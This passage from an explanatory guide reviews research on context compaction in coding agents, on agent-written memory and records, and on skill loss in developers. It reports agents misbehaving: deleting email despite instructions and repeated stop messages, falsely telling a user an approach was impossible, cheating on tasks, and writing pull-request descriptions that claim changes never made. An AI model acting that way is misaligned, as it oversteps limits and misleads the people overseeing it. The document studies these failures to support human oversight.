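Here zₜ is the text the model has at step t, aₜ is its action, oₜ is the result, and ⊕ means adding text to the end. |z′| is the length of z′ in tokens, B is the token budget, and C is whatever does the compacting. Each step adds the latest action and its result to the context. If the context still fits within the budget, it stays as it is. Otherwise, C replaces it with a shorter version.

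That shorter version is also the input to the next compaction. Once a summary omits an instruction, later summaries will omit it too, unless the programmer, the agent or a reloaded file repeats it. If an instruction had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

Summaries grow much less than the texts they summarise. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise texts of 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The average summary grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000, and asking for a "very detailed" one made little difference. Ten summaries of the same text differed in length and content, generally more so when the text was long. These models are older and mostly small, but one good summary is still weak evidence that the next will be good.

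### Which instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues ran recent large models on tasks that take hours, such as rebuilding a command-line program without its source code. The prompt for that task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9, although the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

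The missing rules didn't cause the cheating that Salle and colleagues saw, because it began before the first compaction.

They also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of developers' logs. A model listed 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and a second model judged whether the next summary included each one.

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
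|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All kinds | 19% |

Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It doesn't need a prohibition to continue. An agent can also recover much of what it was building from the files it has written, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation. The researchers didn't track what the agents did next, so the study doesn't show how often a missing instruction led to a violation.

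*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much heavier losses with smaller models. The summarisers retained 17% of the instructions that the researchers planted in long conversations, and at most 28.6% of 126 real constraints from software bug reports. Most tests made the planted instructions hard to retain by putting them at the very start of 100,000 tokens of other material. Instructions near the end generally survived more often, and opening an instruction with "This is an important constraint:" raised one summariser's retention from 24% to 38%.

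Keeping the constraints in a list separate from the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model maintain this list by reading only the user's messages, and they attached the list to each summary. It contained 90–95% of the planted instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, models obeyed the instruction 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, which is close to guessing.

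Decisions can disappear in the same way. Woolford and Suzuki describe a session in which an agent worked out how to do exactly what the user had asked, but stated the decision only in its reasoning. After the first compaction, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers restarted the session from just before that point with compaction switched off, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They then tried three compaction methods, 35 times each. Their own method, which keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text, preserved the plan about twice as often as the harness's standard summary. This is a single case, chosen because it had gone wrong, and the researchers were testing their own tool. But this kind of failure is particularly awkward for a supervisor, who could easily mistake the agent's false claim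 for a finding.

### The OpenClaw email incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to an email inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. It deleted email anyway, though accounts differ on how much. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real one was big enough to trigger compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

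This explanation comes from Yue and is probably incomplete. Screenshots show that the agent kept issuing commands despite three messages within three minutes telling it to stop. Losing the original instruction doesn't explain why it continued after those messages. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces another post, in which Yue mentioned deleting all the "be proactive" instructions beforehand and possibly missing one. Jarmak points out that a task can fail after compaction for other reasons.

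Wang and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the mechanism. They gave a mailbox to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens they compacted the session and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
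| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted email in two of them. It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing. So compaction can cause this kind of accident, at least with this model. Repeating the instruction made deletions less common but didn't prevent them all.

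### What summaries add

A summary can also contain things that never happened. A model that has to list next steps will produce some even if nobody has decided on any. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries made with OpenClaw's summary request on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated everyday applications. About 68% of the entries under "Open TODOs" had no basis in any output from the applications or in the previous summary, compared with 3% of the entries under exact identifiers. The 68% is an upper limit because the checking model was strict.

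Most unsupported entries do no harm. Min and Chen found them correct almost as often as supported ones (91% against 92%). But they also traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent had been carrying out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no supporting evidence and another three contradicted the evidence. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into sending the whole list, so the agent sent titles the friend hadn't asked for.

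Min and Chen then had a separate model score each entry for whether it had a source, and deleted the ones that didn't. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of AppWorld tasks that the agent solved in all three of three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% with no compaction. The gain was between 2 and 9 points in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The method may suit programming sessions less well. In these tests the user gave one instruction, which stayed in the context throughout, so deleting an entry that restated it was usually safe. In a conversation, the summary may be the only remaining record of an earlier message.

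### The effect on results

Min, Wu and colleagues also used AppWorld, with a budget of only 4,096 tokens, so that compaction happened often. The table gives the average success rate over two runs of 168 tasks.

| Method | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Drop the oldest history | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| Summarise with OpenClaw's request | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summarise with an improved request | 77.1% | 84.5% |

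Kimi did worse with ordinary summaries than with no record of the older history. Lost facts can't be the whole explanation, because an agent can look up almost anything in AppWorld again. The researchers think summaries make it harder for the agent to keep track of where it is in the task. When they ran the agent from the same point with and without the new summary, its first action hit an error about 11 percentage points more often with the summary. Agents also repeated more lookups. The researchers improved the request for a summary by comparing better and worse summaries written at the same point, and the new wording was enough to remove the whole loss for Kimi.

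The model that writes the summary also matters. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the coding agent and changed only the summariser, testing each on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bug reports. The agent fixed 49.0% of the bugs with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The best and worst results differ by 13 bugs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Training GLM-4.7-Flash to both code and summarise, with rewards only for finished tasks, raised its success rate by a similar amount, to 56.0%.

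A summary has to be written before it is known what the agent will need next. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking the summary against what the agent does next. The agent keeps working from the full history while another process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken about four more steps on a coding task. A judge model then compares the summary with those steps. If the agent relied on something that the summary lacks or contradicts, the system repairs the summary before switching to it.

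Checking the summary raised success rates on SWE-bench Verified. The largest gain was for a small Qwen model, from 22.0% to 30.8%, and the smallest was for Seed-OSS-36B, from 38.0% to 40.6%. Writing the summary in parallel without the check saved time but didn't improve accuracy. About 90% of the failures were omissions. In one of the others, the original request was to remove a function's calls from `a.py` and leave `b.py` alone. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

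All three experiments used very short budgets or fairly small models. Salle and colleagues' results are a better guide for current models with large windows. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. On replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 and above. Having a small model write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score on the same task from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6's.

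A strong agent with its own files to work from will usually finish the job after a compaction. But it may not follow the instructions about how to do the job, and most benchmark scores don't measure whether it did.

### Hiding old output instead

A harness can also shorten a session without summarising it, by replacing older command output and file contents with a short placeholder and keeping everything else. This works because such output makes up most of a coding agent's history. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with summarising on SWE-bench Verified. Each cell shows the share of bugs fixed and the average cost per bug.

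| Model | Full history | Hide old output | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

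Hiding output did about as well as summarising and was usually slightly cheaper. It also leaves the user's messages intact, so it can't drop a prohibition. But the history keeps growing, though more slowly, so a long enough session will still need a summary.

The savings depend on how the provider charges for cached text, because hiding something in the middle of the history spoils the cache from that point on. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, derive a condition for when removing text pays, assuming the agent's later actions stay the same:

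R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

B is the number of tokens removed, S is the number of tokens after the change that the server must reprocess, R is the number of requests still to come, and c is the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price. Suppose the harness removes 1,000 tokens with 5,000 after them, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Each later request saves the normal price of 100 tokens, but reprocessing adds the normal price of 4,500, so the removal saves money only if more than 45 requests remain.

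Yang and colleagues tested the setting that Lindenbauer and colleagues recommend, which keeps only the latest ten outputs, on 201 tasks with two Qwen models. Without a discount for cached text, this cost 19% and 25% less than leaving the history alone. With cached text at a tenth of the normal price, it cost 116% and 87% more. The success rate barely changed. Summarising cost 22% and 28% more at the discounted price. With a third model, summarising cost 19% less, but the share of bugs the agent fixed fell by 7.8 percentage points. Major providers now charge a tenth of the normal price or less for cached text, so the 2025 result is no longer a good reason to expect savings from hiding outputs one at a time. Hiding outputs in large batches cost only 2–3% more than leaving the history alone.

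### A fluent summary with a line missing

Suppose the agent has been working on the export bug for a few hours. Three things have come up in conversation:

- The programmer has forbidden something: don't regenerate any March file that a shop has already downloaded, because support has to write to those shops first.
- They have rejected an approach. Widening the date range by a day put order 8841 in two files.
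- One question is still open: which time zone applies if a shop moves in the middle of a month?

The harness compacts the session, and the model writes this:

> The monthly export put late orders in the wrong month because it used UTC for the month boundaries. `export/monthly.py` now uses each shop's local time, and the Chicago and Tokyo tests pass. We tried widening the date range but dropped it because order 8841 appeared twice. We still need to decide which time zone to use for a shop that moves mid-month. The next step is to regenerate the March files so that every shop has correct figures.

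The summary omits the programmer's prohibition, and the next step in its last sentence is what the programmer ruled out. The error is easy to miss because the summary reads well, its statements about the past are true, and the next step follows sensibly from the rest.

The agent may now run the export script for every shop. The code changes will look fine in review and all the tests will pass, because the damage is in the files that customers use. The first sign of trouble might be a shop owner asking support why the March file no longer matches the accounts. The other two items would cause different problems if they went missing:

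| Missing item | What the agent might do | When someone would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Replace files that shops already use | When a shop complains, perhaps days later |
| Rejected approach | Widen the date range again | Within minutes, if a test checks for duplicates |
| Open question | Choose a time zone without asking | When a shop moves, perhaps months later |

### How to check a summary

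Most of this procedure takes a minute or two, and it's worth doing mainly when the session contains instructions that aren't written down anywhere else.

1. Compact at a task boundary, such as after committing a working fix, and don't wait for the automatic threshold. There is less half-finished work for the summary to describe. Wang and colleagues also found that summarisers retained more instructions from shorter histories. If the next task has nothing to do with this one, clear the session instead.
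2. Before compacting, write a short list of what has to survive: prohibitions, decisions and their reasons, rejected approaches, open questions, and anything waiting for approval. Do this before reading the summary, because a fluent summary makes it harder to think of what it lacks. Rereading your own messages is a quick way to start. This step depends on having followed the session, so someone who let the agent run unattended may not be able to write the list.
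3. Put prohibitions in a file that the harness reloads, such as the project's main CLAUDE.md. A temporary one needs a note saying when to delete it. If breaking the rule would do serious damage, use a permission setting as well. Lasting notes about decisions can go in a separate record.
4. Tell the summariser what to keep. In Claude Code, this could be `/compact Keep this word for word: do not regenerate March files that shops have downloaded.` It improves the odds without guaranteeing anything. When Wang and colleagues asked specifically for constraints, retention in ordinary chat, their hardest setting, was still below 40%.
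5. Compare the summary with the list, and then check the other way round, asking of each next step who decided on it. We don't know how often people reading a summary notice a missing line, since the experiments above mostly used models as judges.
6. If something is missing, type it in the next message, before the agent does anything else. The inbox experiment is a reminder that this may not be enough for a dangerous action.
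7. Watch the first few steps afterwards. In the coding tests by Chen and colleagues, 88% of the errors that a bad summary caused first showed up within three steps. An agent that starts on something unexpected, or reopens a settled question, is probably working from a faulty summary.

To read the summary in Claude Code, a user may have to open the session's log. Salle and colleagues used such logs to study summaries from real sessions. A quicker check is to ask the agent which instructions, decisions and open questions it is working with. Its answer is a restatement and could differ from the summary, but any prohibition missing from the answer needs repeating either way.

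Users have more control over the summary request than over the finished text. Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw publish their requests, so anyone can look up what the summariser has to include. Open-source harnesses also let users replace the whole compaction method, as Woolford and Suzuki did in Pi with an extension and Salle and colleagues did in OpenCode. For most people, the practical way to edit a summary is to add a sentence to `/compact` beforehand and a correction afterwards.

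## Keeping records for the agent and for yourself

A compaction summary only has to be useful to an agent for the rest of one session. Later sessions and colleagues who take over the project need notes that last longer. Some of these notes guide the agent, and others help people remember what the software does and why. One file can do both, but it only helps people if they read it, and the agent can follow it even if they never do.

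| Record | Who usually writes it | Who reads it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | The agent | The agent, in later sessions | A wrong note keeps affecting the work because nobody looks at it |
| List of past mistakes | The agent or the developer | The agent | It describes one incident too narrowly to prevent the next |
| Skill file | The agent or the developer | The agent, when a task calls for it | The agent never opens it, or it contains advice the agent didn't need |
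| Feature description | The developer, often with the agent's help | People and agents | The feature changes and the description doesn't |
| Decision log | The developer, often with the agent's help | Whoever changes the code later | It gives the choice and leaves out the reason |
| Hand-over note | The agent, on request | Whoever resumes the work | It includes so much that the next step is hard to find |

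### From learning to updating files

Long before coding agents existed, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's framework has five stages:

1. Plan: understand what the machine can do, and settle the goal, the limits and the strategy.
2. Teach: turn the plan into instructions the machine can carry out.
3. Monitor: watch whether the work is going as intended.
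4. Intervene: revise the instructions or take over.
5. Learn: afterwards, think over what happened in order to plan better next time.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined how well this fits coding agents. They watched 19 developers, with between 3 and 26 years of experience, work for about 40 minutes each on a task from their own projects while thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise an agent. From the diagrams and recordings, the researchers derived seven stages:

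| New stage | What the developer does | Closest stage in Sheridan's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, limits and success criteria, which also serve as the agent's first instructions | Plan, and the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
| Review | Inspects and tests the finished work | Part of Monitor |
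| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct the work | Intervene and Teach |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code by hand | Intervene |
| Update Assets | Adds what came up to instruction files, documentation and other shared resources | Learn |

Waiting is a separate stage because developers distinguished it from monitoring. Some briefed another agent while they waited, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Updating assets is optional, and developers often went straight from a successful review to the next plan.

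Park and colleagues then applied the framework to discussions on Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts from three programming forums between May and August 2026, used a model to find the threads with the most detail about supervision, and ended up with 102 threads containing 12,912 comments. In the first 30 threads, they marked 366 passages about reviewing, 230 about updating assets, 204 about planning and only 73 about monitoring. The counts show which activities enthusiasts discuss, not how much time developers spend on them. All but six of the threads came from forums devoted to Claude Code or Codex.

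The developers on Reddit had to keep agents to the intended plan, make sure the code did more than just work, and keep understanding it themselves. They reduced the effort by planning more carefully, assigning some of the monitoring and reviewing to other agents, and turning repeated corrections into reusable files and checks. For example, one developer has the agent record every mistake it makes in a file called MISTAKES.md. Another runs a retrospective at the end of each milestone to edit or add skill files.

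Developers kept some records for themselves. One recommended describing what each feature is supposed to do, without implementation details. Another had a skill that writes down the current work and next steps before a break, to remind the developer when they return.

### When the lesson is in the file and not in the person

The supervisor learns something in Sheridan's last stage but may not in Update Assets, which adds information to the agent's files.

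Suppose the agent fixes the export bug by converting the stored times to local time, which breaks the tax reports. It then adds a note to its list of mistakes that stored times should stay in UTC. That note may well prevent the same mistake in this project. A programmer who worked out what went wrong could also learn, more broadly, that an agent asked to fix how data appears may change the data itself. Knowing this would help the programmer write a brief for a different project, or for an agent that doesn't load the list. If the agent diagnosed and recorded the mistake alone, the programmer may never learn this.

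Still, writing a lesson down doesn't make anyone forget it. A file helps colleagues who weren't there, and nobody needs to memorise details like how long the test suite takes. Developers who write the entry themselves have usually had to work out the cause first, so who does the diagnosis probably matters more than where the result is stored.

Park and colleagues' results don't show that developers have stopped learning. In a 40-minute session, an edited file is much easier to observe than a change in someone's understanding. One Reddit user reads the agent's reasoning partly to learn how to direct it better next time, and another occasionally rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Park and colleagues also showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced what participants drew. They leave the effects of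 supervision on developers' skill and understanding to future work.

### What tools record without being asked

Claude Code, Copilot and Codex now keep records automatically, according to documentation from Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI (*Memories*). Entire, a session recorder made by the company of the same name, collected the logs in SWE-chat.

| Tool | What it writes | How a user reviews it |
|---|---|---|
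| Claude Code's automatic memory, on by default in local sessions | The user's role and preferences, corrections, decisions that aren't evident from the code, and where to find outside information | `/memory` gives access to a folder of text files, which the user can edit or delete |
| Copilot Memory, on by default for individual paid plans | Facts about the project and the user's preferences | Project owners review facts in the project's settings; users review preferences in their own |
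| Codex's memories, off by default as of May 2026 | Preferences, workflows, conventions and known pitfalls from earlier conversations | Users can open the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits |
| Entire, once someone enables it for a project | Prompts, replies, tool calls and file changes, linked to each commit | On Entire's website or from the command line |

Claude Code displays a short message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it writes to memory. The message doesn't include the text, so the user has to open the files to see what the agent will read next time. Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then updates its memories in the background. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a separate opt-in feature that builds memories from what is on the user's screen, and the user can pause it.

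Copilot has the most developed protection against outdated facts. In an example from GitHub (2026), it finds the same version number in three files and saves a note that the numbers must match, with citations to the code. Before using a note like this, Copilot checks the cited code on the current branch. The check works only for facts that code can confirm, so it can't establish whether the tax reports still need UTC. Copilot also deletes notes that go unused for 28 days, so a rule that matters only at the end of the tax year could disappear before anyone needs it.

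A fact saved to shared memory in one developer's session can affect everyone on the project, and since May 2026 the permission prompt for saving a memory has shown who will be able to see it, according to GitHub (2026). Turning shared memory off for a project leaves the existing facts stored. Asking the agent to forget a fact only downvotes it, as Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains, and users have to go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently.

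Entire saves the whole session, so no model has to judge what was important. Each commit message includes an identifier that links to the conversation behind the change. An older version could also generate a summary at each commit, covering the intent, outcome, lessons, points of friction and open items.

### Are agent-written records accurate?

Most of what agents write about their users seems to have some basis. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) had models use developers' past sessions to write skill files describing how each developer likes to work. Two doctoral students then checked 91 claims from ten of these files against the sessions. Both found about 87% of the claims at least weakly supported and insufficient evidence for about one in eight. They disagreed more about the strength of the evidence, with one rating 80% of the claims as fully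 supported and the other 63%.

Agents' descriptions of their code changes are usually not badly wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among the 432 faulty descriptions they classified by hand, the most common problem (45%) was claiming a change the agent hadn't made, followed by leaving out significant changes (22%).

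The true rate of misleading descriptions is probably higher than 1.7%. Gong and colleagues looked for them with an automatic score based on the description's length, the file types it mentioned and the kind of task. In a hand-labelled sample, this score caught only 55% of the misleading descriptions, and it can't detect one that names the right files but gives a false reason for the change.

Reasons are harder to check because they often come from a conversation. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) generated decision records from the transcripts of five real project meetings. The system captured most of the decisions experts had identified, and readers found the drafts clear and useful. Adding retrieved background material gave the records more depth but risked including things nobody had said in the meeting. Software architects in the focus group for *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*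 (2026) also use AI to write decision records, but insist on human judgment for the reasons.

An accurate record may still not help the agent. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, which replayed sessions from 13 developers, agents scored 65.3 out of 100 without a skill file, 67.6 with one about the right developer, and 67.8 with one about a different developer. They scored 68.4 with a general file drawn from all the developers, which was the only statistically significant gain. Personal files seemed to help when the developer had done at least six similar tasks before, but that result comes from only 12 tasks. A model playing the developer gave the feedback, and another model judged the results.

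Tests of skill files about how to do a task have produced mixed results. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that an agent wrote in one session and used in a fresh one lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having none, while skills curated by people raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. The system in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which also evaluates the skills it creates, did better with its own skills (85.2%) than with human ones (81.2%). In the same comparison, Claude Code and Codex did slightly worse with their own skills than with human ones. These results fit Shepard and Albrecht's finding that a generated instruction file helped much more after rounds of testing.

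### Who reads them

Agents do read many of their own notes. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) traced 3,033 occasions in 557 SWE-chat sessions when an agent read, searched or wrote documentation. Agents' working notes, such as plans and logs, accounted for 25.1% of these occasions and instruction files for 35.4%, compared with 1.3% for API reference manuals. Agents wrote or edited documentation almost as often as they consulted it (1,401 times against 1,615). A program and a language model sorted the files into types, and nobody checked the sorting by hand.

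An agent may not use the notes available to it. In one test reported in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent had memory tools, instructions to use them and a store of facts relevant to its task, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. Loading the notes automatically, as Claude Code does with its index, avoids this problem but takes up some of the context window.

People read these records much less. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use agents across several projects. Eleven rarely looked at individual memory entries, and ten typically checked the memory only after something had gone wrong. One opened Codex's memory list during the interview and found over a thousand lines, many of them details of how Codex had carried out past tasks. The developers also rarely read instruction files in full once the files had grown.

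Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a tool could change this. They had 132 people each build two small rental websites with an agent over four sessions. One group had automatic memory and could view a summary of it, and another shared a text file with the agent. The third used MemoSync, their own tool, which prompts the person to approve new memories, shows the ones the agent is about to use, and reports afterwards whether the agent followed them.

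| Average per person | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times they looked at the memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Accuracy about what the agent had stored | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Score for the finished websites | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |

People with the shared file had the lowest accuracy, even though they could read all of it. Evidently, people who can open a record don't necessarily know what is in it. MemoSync users looked at the memory far more often, partly because the tool put it in front of them, and they didn't report a heavier workload.

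The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. The questionnaire showed people each stored note and asked how fully they thought the agent had remembered it. Every note was fully stored, so the highest rating was always correct, and a confident person would score well without knowing what the agent had remembered. MemoSync already led in website scores in the first session, before much memory had built up, so its lead may be partly due to the tool's other checks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the code.

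Nine developers later used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working while writing a paper, and returned to a warning that the agent hadn't followed a stored item. Previously, this developer would have missed the problem. But several wanted fewer requests for confirmation, for instance when they had already stated a simple naming preference.

### One decision recorded three ways

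Suppose the export team now settles its open question of which time zone to use when a shop moves mid-month. The agent suggests the shop's current time zone, because this needs no new data. The programmer objects. If the Chicago shop moves to Tokyo in April, order 8841, placed at 20:30 on 31 March in Chicago, counts as an order from 10:30 on 1 April in Tokyo. It is already in the March file, so it would appear in the April file too. They decide to store the shop's time zone with each order when the customer places it.

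A session recorder saves the full transcript. For a session of 60,000 tokens, that is about 150 pages, mostly source files and test output, with the programmer's objection in one message somewhere in the middle. The reason is in the transcript, but readers will look for it only if they already suspect there was one.

The agent's summary takes a few seconds to read:

> Added a `shop_zone` column to orders and changed the monthly export to use it. Filled in the column for existing orders using each shop's current time zone. Added a test for a shop that moves from Chicago to Tokyo. All export tests pass.

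All of this is correct, and the second sentence is worth a reviewer's attention, because any shop that has moved now has the wrong time zone on its old orders. But the summary leaves out why the column exists. A year later, somebody may notice that the column nearly always matches the shop's time zone and ask an agent to remove the duplicate data. The test would then fail, and an agent that hasn't been given the reason for the test might delete it too.

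The programmer's note is about as short:

> An order belongs to the month it was placed in, according to the shop's time zone at that moment, so we store the zone with the order. Shops do their accounts from these files, so an order must never change month. Using the shop's current zone would need no new column, but we rejected it because an order can end up in two files when a shop moves. We should reconsider this if one shop can sell from several time zones.

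| A later reader's question | Transcript | Agent's summary | Programmer's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed in the code? | Yes, after a search | Yes | Only in outline |
| Why not use the shop's current time zone? | Yes, after a search | No | Yes |
| Where did old orders get their time zone? | Yes, after a search | Yes | No |
| When should we reconsider? | Only if it came up | No | Yes |

The three records work well together, since the first two take the programmer almost no effort. The note needs a place where people will find it. Many teams keep architecture decision records, which briefly state the context, the decision and its consequences. According to *Lore* (2026), these records cover large choices, such as which database to use, but miss the far more numerous small ones. It adds that the separate files often go out of date. *Lore* proposes putting the reasons in the commit message,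 which stays attached to the change it explains. But nobody can update an old commit message after a change of mind, so the commit that reverses the decision should mention the earlier one.

An agent could also draft the note, because the objection is in its context window. But if the programmer rejected the idea without giving a reason, the agent might invent a plausible one, and a later reader couldn't tell that it was invented. The programmer should at least check the reason and the rejected alternative, and preferably write those two sentences before looking at the draft. Anyone who can't write them probably doesn't understand the decision well enough to approve it.

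## What studies of people show about skill and understanding

Tools now draft instruction files, write summaries and keep notes, so programmers get less practice at doing these things themselves. The usual name for the harm this might cause is deskilling, but people use the word for three different outcomes:

- Losing an ability. A programmer could once list everything a summary had to keep, and after a year of automatic compaction no longer can.
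- Never acquiring it. A new programmer has only ever worked with automatic compaction and hasn't learned to make such a list.
- No longer needing it. Agents have become so reliable at carrying instructions over that the list makes no difference.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a group of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system without AI. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, whose team studied the accountants, expects that some future programmers will never learn the foundations of coding because they will lack hands-on experience.

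Each outcome needs a different test. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test the same people without the tool, before and after a period of using it. To find out whether people fail to acquire a skill, they can set two groups of learners the same work, give only one group the tool, and then test both without it. To find out whether people still need a skill, they would have to compare the results of supervisors who have it with the results of supervisors who lack it, while both use the tool.

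Some studies instead measure comprehension, which is how well people understand a particular piece of code. Skilled programmers can do badly on such a test if they accepted the code without reading it.

### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of the developers could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging.

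The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to work them out alone. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

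The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could read the developer's current code and write a complete solution on request, but it wasn't an agent. Shen and Tamkin didn't test an agent, but they expect agents to reduce learning even more, because several people seemed to learn while working out what to ask. If they are right, developers who write a careful brief may keep some of the learning they would lose by pasting in a ticket.

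After watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to check their own understanding | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
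| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by handing over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by the number of people, the top three rows average about 69%, slightly more than the group without the assistant, and the bottom three about 33%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and someone who already half understands a subject finds it easier to ask about concepts, so these averages don't show that the assistant does no harm to people who ask good questions. The 86% comes from two people. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its account of the trial that the analysis doesn't establish that these habits caused the scores.

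This trial is good evidence about failing to learn a skill, at least over an hour, but it can't show whether people lose a skill they already have, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread, and they left code-writing questions out of the quiz, partly because a web search or an AI query can easily fix a syntax error.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the gap might have closed later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) checked whether a similar gap lasted two days. They gave computer science students introductory C problems to solve with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the web search group 69%. On questions about the work they had just done, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and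 the web search group 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%.

Both groups forgot little, and about the same amount, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less to begin with. Some questions covered general programming and others covered the details of the students' own solutions, so the result reflects both skill and comprehension. The students were near the start of their degrees, and most people who supervise agents at work know far more than they did.

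### Understanding code that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent with 54 computer science students. They built a small web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half used Aider, an open-source agent that edits the user's files and lets the user accept or reject each change. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code, helped only with syntax, and gave generic examples of at most five lines. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

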